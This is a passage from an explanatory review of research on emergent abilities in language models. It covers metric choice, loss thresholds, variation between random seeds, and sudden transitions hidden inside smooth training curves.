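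The metric alone can't easily explain some details of the 2022 curves. The kink in the loss on the phonetic-alphabet task also appears on the other two tasks where the model writes out an answer, modified arithmetic and word unscrambling. On each task, the loss starts to fall faster at about the model size where the score starts to rise. Exact match cannot have produced these kinks, because the loss is calculated without it.

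For three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues also tracked the probabilities that the models gave to the wrong options. As LaMDA grew, the average log-probabilities of the correct and wrong options both rose. Wei and colleagues attributed this to larger models giving fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Lower confidence can reduce a model's loss without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99. It is right half the time, and its average loss is 2.3. A second model with no more knowledge gives each option a probability of about 0.5. It is also right half the time, but its average loss is 0.69.

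In the LaMDA results, the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong options separated at a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially at that point. Part of the earlier fall in loss may therefore have come from hedging. Hedging also improves the Brier score, so a smooth Brier curve does not necessarily mean that a model was steadily getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. The data are limited, since one of the three tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so each one changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

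BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, were among the partial-credit metrics that rose as sharply as the original scores. Wei and colleagues plotted every metric that BIG-bench provided for three tasks with written answers. They left out word unscrambling and another word-manipulation task because partial credit for whole words makes little sense there.

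Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that BLEU and ROUGE are also sharp metrics. BLEU multiplies the proportions of matching phrases of one, two, three and four words. An answer that perfectly matches a three-word reference can therefore still score 0, because neither contains a four-word phrase. In their simulations, the version of ROUGE that BIG-bench uses falls steeply when the error rate per token rises only from 5 to 10 percent.

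This reply considerably weakens the evidence from partial credit, but it doesn't explain the kinks in the loss, which are better evidence that something about the models' progress changed at those sizes.

### When a gradual score hides a change of method

A model can also switch to a different method while its edit distance improves steadily. For example, three hypothetical models might add pairs of four-digit numbers in different ways. The smallest knows how long the answer should be, and that a five-digit answer must start with 1, but fills in the other digits at random. The middle one adds each column correctly but never carries. The largest does ordinary addition. On random pairs, they would score roughly as follows.

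| Method | Exact match | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right length, random digits | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| Column sums without carrying | 17% | 1.5 |
| Ordinary addition | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong digits falls by 2.1 and then by 1.5, which looks like steady progress. Exact match rises by 17 points and then by 83. Each model has learned something the previous one lacked entirely, but the wrong-digit column doesn't show this.

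The example also shows how partial credit can reward digits that require little skill. When two four-digit numbers have a five-digit sum, the first digit is always 1, and the last digit never depends on a carry. If each digit is one token, a model can improve considerably on edit distance before it learns to carry, which is the part of addition that people find hard.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance reflects reasoning, because it ignores the size of an error. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but gets the same edit distance as one that answers 9725, since each has one wrong token. Scoring answers by their numerical distance from the correct sum can also mislead, because a model that rounds both numbers to the nearest thousand would often come close without being able to add them exactly.

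Whether GPT-3's models went through stages like these is an empirical question that neither metric can settle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends a continuous metric as only one of several checks on a claim of emergence. The others include analysing easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples and looking for measurements inside the model that change before the visible jump. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) go further, arguing that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish emergence without evidence of a new internal mechanism.

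### Whether exact match is the right thing to measure

Jason Wei accepts that performance on some tasks improves smoothly under metrics that give partial credit, but denies that this makes emergence less significant. Wei argues that users want exactly right answers, and also compares a benchmark to an objective that researchers optimise. If a benchmark gives credit for nearly correct sums, researchers may end up with models that produce nearly correct sums.

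His argument is about which metric to use for judging a model's usefulness, and Schaeffer and colleagues could accept it without giving up their explanation of the curves. They say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study measuring whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds.

Wei also points to chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Small models do worse with it than when they answer directly, and large ones do much better. He suggests that small models confuse themselves because they can't sustain a long chain of reasoning. The metric stays the same and only the prompt changes, so anyone who attributes the effect to scoring would have to explain why the prompt hurts small models and helps large ones.

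In a post on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak says he thinks Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many abrupt curves disappear under another metric, but he doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. In long chains of reasoning, one mistake can ruin the rest. A proof with one false step is invalid whichever metric is used, so the scoring rule is part of the task.

### From a smoother curve to a forecast

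Schaeffer and colleagues use the word "predictable" alongside "smooth" and "continuous", but their experiments test predictability only in a limited sense. They predicted how changing the metric, test size or answer length would affect the curves, and those predictions largely held. They did not fit a curve to the three smaller GPT-3 models and use it to forecast the accuracy of the fourth, which would have been a hard test because the fourth model is so much larger than the rest.

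Wei writes that a smoothly improving substitute for exact match would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when exact match will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any substitute allowed this. He notes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with about a thousandth of its training compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from models with half the compute.

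Barak makes the same point about whole tasks. A developer who can precisely forecast the next model's loss may still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. The computer scientist Tianshi Li made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), saying that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. In that sense, she considers the abilities still unpredictable.

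Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious between the first version of their paper and the final one. In the May 2023 preprint, they described metric choice as "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", though they added that language models might still have such abilities. In the published version, they described it as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They also added a section on limitations, where they repeated that models may have emergent abilities and noted that they could not query several of the models in question, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla.

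They also gave more room to rival explanations. One is that the power law itself changes at certain sizes, which would make some jumps real. In the final version, they allow that this explanation and their own could both be true, for different abilities. Another is that language consists of many separate skills, which a network learns one by one, and that a network can do a task once it is large enough to have learned every skill the task needs. They call this hypothesis very interesting and say it deserves more study.

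Later reviewers mostly take a similar view. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have since observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics too.

A year after showing that a different metric could smooth out the curves, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the forecasting problem with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They note that researchers can predict pretraining loss well, but that the evidence is much less conclusive for specific downstream abilities, and they look for the reason that forecasts of those abilities failed.

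## Training models of many sizes to see whether the jumps remain

The published curves mostly come from a few model sizes with one training run at each, so re-scoring old answers can't show how models of sizes in between, or a second run at the same size, would have scored. Two research groups have trained their own models to find out. One varied model size and the amount of training text, then plotted the scores against pretraining loss. The other trained hundreds of small models that differed only in random seed, which sets a run's starting weights and the order of its data.

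### Equal loss, equal scores

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models on the same English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers tested them about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on between 33 and 500 billion tokens.

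The 12 tests came in six pairs, each with one test in English and one in Chinese. They covered general knowledge, everyday inference, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and mathematical word problems. On all 12, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. A small model trained on a lot of text performed like a larger one trained on less. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against training compute instead, the three large models followed separate curves on most tasks.

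On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were the MMLU exam, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes scored at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.11 for the correct token. Their scores then climbed gradually. Question format doesn't explain the difference, because scores on RACE, an English reading test with multiple-choice questions much like MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests are harder.

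Only the three long training runs provide evidence for this threshold, because the 28 smaller models all ended up near chance on the four late tests and so never showed the rise. The researchers also checked their results on two model families trained by other groups, Meta's LLaMA and the open research models called Pythia. In both, models with equal loss mostly got equal scores. But the researchers couldn't test the threshold on either family, because even the largest Pythia model was at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not published the necessary curves for LLaMA.

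### Why the Brier score can improve at chance

The flat stretch on the exams could have come from the multiple-choice grading, so Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct option also began to improve only when the loss fell below the threshold, but the Brier score improved more steadily and was already getting better before that point. The Brier score result seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, who had used the same metric to remove sudden rises from LaMDA's results.

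But hedging alone can improve a Brier score, and Du and colleagues worked out by how much on a four-option exam. If a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, its score on every question is

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75.

A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is right and 1² + 1² = 2 when A is wrong. The correct answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, so this model averages 1.5. If it learned to give each option a probability of 1/4, its Brier score would halve to 0.75 (lower is better), although its answers still wouldn't depend on the questions. On both exams, the models did not beat 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

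The probability of the correct option doesn't have this problem. If a model's probabilities are unrelated to the question, the correct option gets 0.25 on average, however confident the model is. The flat stretch on this metric is therefore better evidence of a real threshold than the argument about the Brier score.

Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, which would put the score for even guessing at 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than even guessing, and the smooth improvement before it may have been a change in confidence. However, a model can score worse than even guessing and still pick the right option more often than chance. For example, a model that is always certain and picks the right option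 out of four 40 percent of the time has an undivided Brier score of 1.2, compared with 0.75 for even guessing. On MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy was at chance too, so the poor Brier scores there did reflect an inability to answer the questions.

The continuous metrics covered only the two exams. Du and colleagues scored both sets of mathematics problems by exact match, so the scoring rule could still explain part of the flat stretch on those problems.

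### A kink, and how far the rule extends

Based on these results, Du and colleagues proposed defining an ability as emergent if it is absent from models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. In their formula, normalised performance is 0 when the loss L is at or above a threshold η, and f(L) below it, where f rises as the loss falls. The formula would allow a jump at η, but the measured scores climbed gradually from chance, so the researchers found a kink rather than a jump. There is no reason to expect a continuous metric to remove this kind of kink, since the models with loss above the threshold really were no better than guessing.

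The definition also covers the older one, which is based on model size. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach. A model's loss falls below η once N exceeds N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). As L∞ approaches η, the required size grows without limit, and if L∞ is above η, no model trained on that much text will acquire the ability.

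*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that even a continuous curve can contain a practically important jump if it crosses from below the baseline to above it. Crossing the baseline is a reasonable test of when an ability has become useful, but a curve can cross it without any change in slope, so the crossing alone is not evidence of a kink.

The figure of 2.2 can't be applied directly to other models, because loss depends on how predictable the training text is and how the tokenizer divides it. If tokens average four characters, a loss of 2.2 per token is 0.55 per character. If they averaged five characters, equally good predictions would give a loss of 2.75 per token. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring all models on one public text, with a correction for vocabulary size. Later researchers have measured loss per character instead, and *Forecasting Downstream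 Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models in which loss per character correlated closely with scores on 12 benchmarks.

Other experiments have tested whether equal loss always means equal ability:

- *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the rule on a small scale. Models of several sizes, trained on synthetic sequences, began to recall earlier items at nearly the same loss, although the smallest model departed from the pattern on one measure.
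- *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found an exception among models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Adding parameters kept lowering the pretraining loss, but past a certain size it made the models worse at mathematics.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed in a single training setting. In three of five groups, some models with a lower loss did worse on reasoning tests after further training. This is less direct evidence, because Du and colleagues tested their models without any further training.

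*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known counterexample. According to Berti and colleagues, Elhady's team took a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained mostly on English and trained copies of it further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, either alone or with some English. Copies trained with and without English predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the copy trained with some English gained eight points within 2,000 training steps, while the other lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt and never made a comparable gain.

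Du and colleagues claimed equal scores only for models trained on the same text. These two copies were trained on different text, so the result does not directly contradict that claim, although Berti and colleagues say it does. The result shows that loss measured on one kind of text can miss a large difference in ability.

### Why a threshold might exist

Berti and colleagues also object that Du and colleagues found only a correlation, so some third factor may both lower the loss and produce the ability. They add that Du and colleagues' models cover only about two orders of magnitude in size. An experiment in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) suggests one possible cause.

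Gu and colleagues invented biographies for 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture, then tested them on completing sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". Accuracy was near zero for small models but rose quickly to more than 60 percent past a critical size, which was smaller when biographies made up more of the text. Accuracy was scored by exact match, but they report that the transition also appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric.

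Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity to store information and uses it where it will lower the total loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls as A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity and A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity used for web text then lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. The benefit of storing a biography depends on how often it appears in training. For a small model, web text is always the better use of capacity, but because the biographies all appear equally often, they all become worth storing at about the same model size.

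Longer training did not make up for a small model or a small share of biographies. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost none after seeing each about 3,000 times. The share of biographies a model needed before it began to learn them followed a power law in model size, so the threshold was predictable. Gu and colleagues confirmed this pattern with facts from Wikipedia. A sharp rise in scores can therefore be real and still predictable. A broad test of knowledge might still improve smoothly, because ordinary text contains facts of every frequency, which models would begin to store at many different sizes.

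### Two clusters of training runs

Du and colleagues trained each of their models once, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained up to 250 copies at each size. Their models were small transformers that learned either to add numbers or to count from one number to another. The researchers tested whether the models could handle longer problems than any they had trained on. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

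At many model sizes, some runs solved most of the longer problems and the rest solved almost none, even though they all had the same architecture, data and training settings.

Suppose every run either succeeds and scores 90 percent or fails and scores 5 percent, and the chance of success grows with model size. The curve of scores against size can then rise suddenly.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Most common score |
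|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises gradually, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 percent. Someone who trains one model of each size has about a 52 percent chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes after it. The result would look like a fixed threshold, but another researcher who repeated the experiment might find the threshold at a different size. The score also has a 44 percent chance of falling at least once as the models get bigger.

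The real runs behaved much the same way. On the addition task, the most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size, while the average over all 200 runs rose more smoothly. The share of runs scoring above 20 percent and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues selected one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. Using the same seed number at different sizes doesn't make the runs related, so each of these curves is a series of separate draws.

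The experiments also suggest why some scores fall with model size before they rise, a pattern that no rescaling can turn into steady progress. When Zhao and colleagues made the counting models wider, average accuracy declined and then recovered. The runs that succeeded kept improving throughout, and the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

### Whether the clusters come from the metric

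Exact match could have created the two clusters by turning small differences between runs into success or failure. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. This is a natural continuous counterpart to exact match, because a single wrong token is enough to fail exact match. They also gave the model the correct preceding tokens, so that one mistake could not cause others. The addition runs still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out but still visible as a separate group where failure was common enough.

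Zhao and colleagues chose a measure based on the worst token because errors were rare, and an average over all tokens would have hidden the failures. Counting wrong tokens instead would make the two groups look closer together, but they would still differ because only one group can reliably add longer numbers.

They also found a real threshold, but at a smaller size than a single run would usually suggest. Every addition model failed at the smallest sizes. Once models had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use) per layer, a cluster of highly successful runs appeared suddenly rather than gradually separating from the failures. On the counting task, models with one layer were nearly perfect on the sequence lengths they were trained on, but always failed on longer ones, however wide the models were.

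Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the skill requires. If so, supporters of emergence are right that some models are too small to learn a skill, but they may overestimate the minimum size. A model above the minimum can still fail to learn the skill because of its random seed.

### From toy problems to language models

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the models on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They report repeating this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 repetitions for the larger model.

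When the practice questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10 percent, they split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score for guessing. Once the share passed 20 percent, every copy scored around 25 percent or better. The larger model needed fewer practice questions and had no cluster near zero at 10 percent.

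The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. They found a departure so large that it would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if the true distribution had only one peak. The models' loss on their training text, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak. Runs with similar pretraining loss can therefore differ in what they can do. Du and colleagues could not have seen this, because they trained each model only once.

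This is weaker evidence about language models than the number of runs suggests. Resetting the top of a model leaves most of what it has learned in place, so the 80 runs were not independent attempts to learn language. Zhao and colleagues explain that the failed models scored near zero, far below what guessing would earn, because they did not give answers in the multiple-choice format at all. The clusters therefore mostly separate models that learned the format from models that didn't, and reveal much less about which models learned the facts in the exam.

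Another of their experiments avoids the first problem by training small models from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. When 90 percent of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, models with three layers averaged about 70 percent on questions that told the two rules apart. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent, and some scored 0 because they had consistently learned the simpler rule.

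The average over seeds was not always smooth in this experiment either. It jumped from near zero to about 80 percent when sentences favouring the correct rule rose from 0 to 10 percent of the mixture. Neither averaging over seeds nor using a continuous metric guarantees a gradual curve.

### Replications since 2025

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using language models fully pretrained from random starting weights. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers it had already seen once. Some of the smaller models learned this and others of the same size never did, but all ten models succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

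This largely answers the objection that Zhao and colleagues had reset only the top of each model. Baherwani and colleagues judged success by whether the correct token was the most likely one, which is a threshold. But they also tracked the correct token's probability, which rose abruptly during training too. They acknowledge that their models are all under 1 billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary. Their main results use one prompt per task, though they report that tests with several prompts agree.

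Similar clusters can appear outside language modelling. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), a program learned to solve equations by trial and error. Under one training method, six of eight runs learned to solve a broad range of equations, and the other two stalled. In the stalled runs, at least 85 percent of the equations solved during training were the easiest kind. The researchers compare this to the findings of Zhao and colleagues, though eight runs are too few to estimate the chance of success precisely.

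Some skills depend less on the seed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied attention heads that let a model continue repeated patterns. In each of six training setups, these heads formed at nearly the same point for all three seeds. An occasional failure could easily go unseen with so few seeds, but the result suggests that some sudden changes happen at a fairly consistent point in training.

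Researchers can also miss clusters because of how they summarise their runs. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty Pythia training runs, reports the median score and the range covered by the middle half of the seeds. If one run in ten failed completely, readers could not tell from either number.

### What remains of the metric explanation

These experiments show that a continuous metric does not always reveal steady progress, which rules out the strongest form of the claim that metrics create the jumps. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss was low enough. In the experiments on biographies and addition, sharp differences between models remained when the researchers measured loss.

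These results don't refute the narrower claim that Schaeffer and colleagues settled on, that the choice of metric may explain some of the published cases. Du and colleagues found smooth improvement on eight of their 12 tests, and the sharpest results since then come from small models or artificial tasks. It's also unclear which explanation fits GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition. OpenAI's published curve has only one model at each size, so it can't show whether another 13-billion-parameter run might have learned to add.

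These results mean that a finer metric may not be enough when testing small models for a dangerous skill. If a tenth of runs at some size would acquire the skill, a developer who trains one model of that size has a 90 percent chance of missing it. The developer would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, which is feasible for the tiny networks in these experiments but not for the largest language models.

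## Sudden changes inside a smooth training run

A harsh scoring rule can make gradual learning look sudden, but averaging can hide sudden changes. Pretraining loss is an average, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that a model learns each thing gradually. To look more closely, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during a single training run and measure much narrower quantities than the overall loss.

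### How an average hides jumps

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally common skills to learn. Its loss on each skill is 1 until it learns that skill, and 0 afterwards. If it learns one skill every 100 steps, the average loss falls by a thousandth each time, and a chart of the whole run looks like a straight line from 1 to 0.

If the model instead learned each skill gradually over 2,000 steps, starting a new one every 100 steps, the line would look almost the same. The shape of the average depends mainly on when the model learns each skill, and hardly at all on how suddenly. A drop becomes visible only when the model learns many skills at the same time. If 300 of them depended on a single discovery, the average would fall by 0.3 at once.

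Loss curves for single tokens suggest that real training runs contain many small drops. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) recorded the loss on a million tokens throughout training, divided the run into ten periods, and picked five tokens with a clear signal from each. The loss on these tokens consistently fell from one level to a lower one within a limited stretch of training, and the timing varied widely between tokens. But picking clear signals favours tokens with a clean drop, so these fifty can't show how common such drops are among the million.

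A measure of one ability can also reveal a change that barely shows in the overall loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Olsson and colleagues (2022) compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The difference measures how much the additional earlier text improves the model's predictions. It changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when the attention heads that continue repeated patterns were forming. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

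### A power law built from steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the scaling laws themselves come from averaging over jumps. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, and that a model either has or lacks each one. They also assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that how often text requires each quantum follows a power law.

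In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount. The kth most common quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Once a model has learned the n most common quanta, its remaining reducible loss comes from the rarer ones, whose shares add up to a total roughly proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

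If α were 1, ten times as many quanta would cut the reducible loss by about 90 percent. The exponents measured for language models are closer to 0.08, so the same increase would cut it by only about 17 percent.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They trained a small network to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-bit string was odd or even. There were 500 versions of the problem, each with its own three positions, and their frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, and the drops came at different points in training. The average over all versions fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicted. Since the researchers built the data to satisfy their assumptions, this shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that it does so in language.

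The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding those that represent the vocabulary). On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting the latter tokens depends on many quanta, as a person's height depends on many genes. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve can be explained as the sum of many small steps.

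They also sorted tokens into candidate skills automatically and found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the expected power law, a result they call tentative.

If a model must see a quantum a fixed number of times to learn it, the theory predicts that the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than the exponent for size. Kaplan and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.076, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

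### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

If a token depends on several skills, its loss curve is also an average that can hide jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the skills by splitting the loss twice, first by example and then by direction in weight space. A model's weights, which are most of its parameters, can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Each training step moves the point, and the movement has a component along any chosen direction, just as a walk north-east is partly northward and partly eastward.

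Their method, called POLCA, works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the researchers find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out any that earlier directions already cover. They discard directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run.
2. For each token and direction, they multiply the slope of the token's loss by the distance the weights moved, then add a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the weights move 0.01, that direction accounts for a change of about −0.02. Adding up these changes over time gives each token a separate curve for each direction.
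3. For each direction, an algorithm groups tokens whose curves have a similar shape and timing. The researchers then look for what the tokens in a group have in common.

The first test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of its answers by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated hundreds from tens and units, but did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. In the group with the most carries, only 51 percent of the digits needed one, which is not far from the share in random sums. With POLCA, 97 percent of the digits in the best group needed a carry.

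Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it begins after the overall loss has levelled off, which happened at about step 1,000. Hidden breakthroughs appeared in 36 percent of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. That group's loss along one direction changed suddenly, although its ordinary loss curve was smooth.

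A sudden fall in loss along one direction may not improve the model's answers, because a rise along another can cancel it. Any smooth curve can also be written as the sum of two abrupt ones. The choice of directions therefore affects what looks sudden, much as the choice of metric does, and Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question. The carrying result is the strongest evidence for their directions, because they could check independently which digits needed a carry. They had no such check for English, where they refined the descriptions by hand after seeing the groups. They also tested only small models, because finding the directions and saving frequent checkpoints take a lot of computing and storage for larger ones.

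### Signs of a transition in generated text

An easier way to look for hidden transitions is to examine what the model writes. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. They ran five seeds for 600 epochs and sampled text during training. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters around epochs 230 to 250. The variety of misspellings peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. The loss curves showed no sign of either change.

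Hong and Hong also counted the correct words in successive stretches of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. For rare, independent events, this ratio is close to 1. The ratio for correct words began near 1 and then fell, while the ratio for misspellings rose towards 1. They argue that the change cannot be an artefact of the metric, because so many measures changed together.

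But simple arithmetic could produce much of this pattern. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for misspellings. As spelling improves, the first ratio falls from 1 and the second rises towards 1, even if the improvement is gradual. Counting correct words is also a form of exact match, since "you" counts only if all three letters are right. This arithmetic doesn't explain the temporary surge in misspellings, which is better evidence of a real reorganisation.

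Hong and Hong acknowledge that they studied one small model on one dataset, and that models in practical use work with tokens larger than single characters. They also haven't linked the word statistics to any change inside the network.

### When the loss itself drops

Some changes are large enough to show in the overall loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in all three runs.

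Two changes in the model's handling of grammar accompanied the drop. Some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, a test made up of pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both transitions remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong scores with continuous measures of attention and relative probability, and also when they measured training by how far the weights had moved rather than by the number of steps.

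To test whether the attention pattern mattered, they trained other copies with a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. These copies never showed the sudden improvement in grammar. After 100,000 steps, they averaged 67 percent on BLiMP, compared with 74 percent for ordinary copies.

In the copies with the penalty, a smooth loss curve hid abrupt changes. After an early drop at about 6,000 steps, their validation loss declined gradually, but their ability to fill in a hidden word improved in jumps, first for long passages and then for progressively shorter ones. In ordinary BERT, the improvements for all lengths seemed to come at once, which may be why its loss fell so steeply. Chen and colleagues caution that they saved fewer checkpoints at that stage, so they could have missed small differences in timing.

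A loss that covers only one task can drop even more clearly. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a small BERT model to fill in missing numbers in 7-by-7 grids. Every row was a mixture of the same two patterns, so the visible numbers contained clues to the missing ones. The loss was the average squared error, which shrinks as the guesses get closer to the correct numbers. It stayed on a plateau for thousands of steps and then fell suddenly at about step 15,000, although the training procedure had not changed.

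Before the drop, the model copied the visible numbers and put values close to zero in the gaps. Afterwards, it computed the missing numbers from the visible ones. The researchers checked this by making the attention heads attend equally to every position, which stopped them from picking out relevant numbers. Before the drop, this did not change the error on missing numbers. In the fully trained model, it raised that error from 0.013 to 0.218, about the same level as before the drop. Each training step used new grids, so the model could not have memorised answers.

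Even on a narrow task, some skills come gradually. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that transformers trained on algebra problems went through the same sequence of plateaus and drops in loss in every run. But the abilities to recognise identity elements and rule out wrong answers developed later, together and without a sharp transition. Whether a loss curve is smooth or abrupt therefore depends on how many skills it averages over, how suddenly the model learns them and whether it learns them at the same time.

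### Grokking

A network's performance can also jump suddenly while its internals change smoothly. In grokking, a network learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly does well on those too. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from abrupt learning, in which the training loss itself drops suddenly, as it did in the grid experiment.

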